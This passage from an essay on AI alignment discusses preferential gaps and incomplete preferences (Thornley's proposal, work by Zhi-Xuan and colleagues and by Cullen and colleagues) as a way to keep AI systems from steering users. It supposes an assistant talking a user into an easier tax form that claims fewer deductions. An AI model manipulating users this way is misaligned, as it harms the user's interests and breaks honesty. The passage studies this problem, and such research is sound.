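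The gaps alone do not guarantee this result, because they only remove the preference for steering the user, and an agent without a preference might still steer by chance. The agent also needs a rule, like the further conditions in Thornley's proposal, that makes it reject an action that does worse under every schedule. Even then, the assistant has no reason to avoid steering that doesn't worsen its results, such as a remark about the quiz that takes no time away from the tax return.

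Someone must also decide where one context ends and the next begins. If all tax work counts as a single context, the assistant may talk the user into an easier form that claims fewer deductions. If each form is a separate context, that incentive disappears, but so does any reason to tell the user that she has picked the wrong form. Good advisers often change what their clients are working on. If a patient asks a medical assistant about headache tablets, for example, the assistant should sometimes persuade him to discuss his symptoms instead. An agent indifferent between contexts would have no motive to do so unless its developers supplied one in another way.

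Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that there may be routes to safety other than incomplete preferences. An agent with a complete ranking might also behave well if it remained uncertain about what people want, and developers who kept powerful systems limited to narrow tasks might never need preferential gaps. They also say it is unclear how to build such gaps into large systems. The gridworld agents that Cullen and colleagues trained had to be neutral only about the length of a game, which is much easier to define and measure than the context of a conversation.
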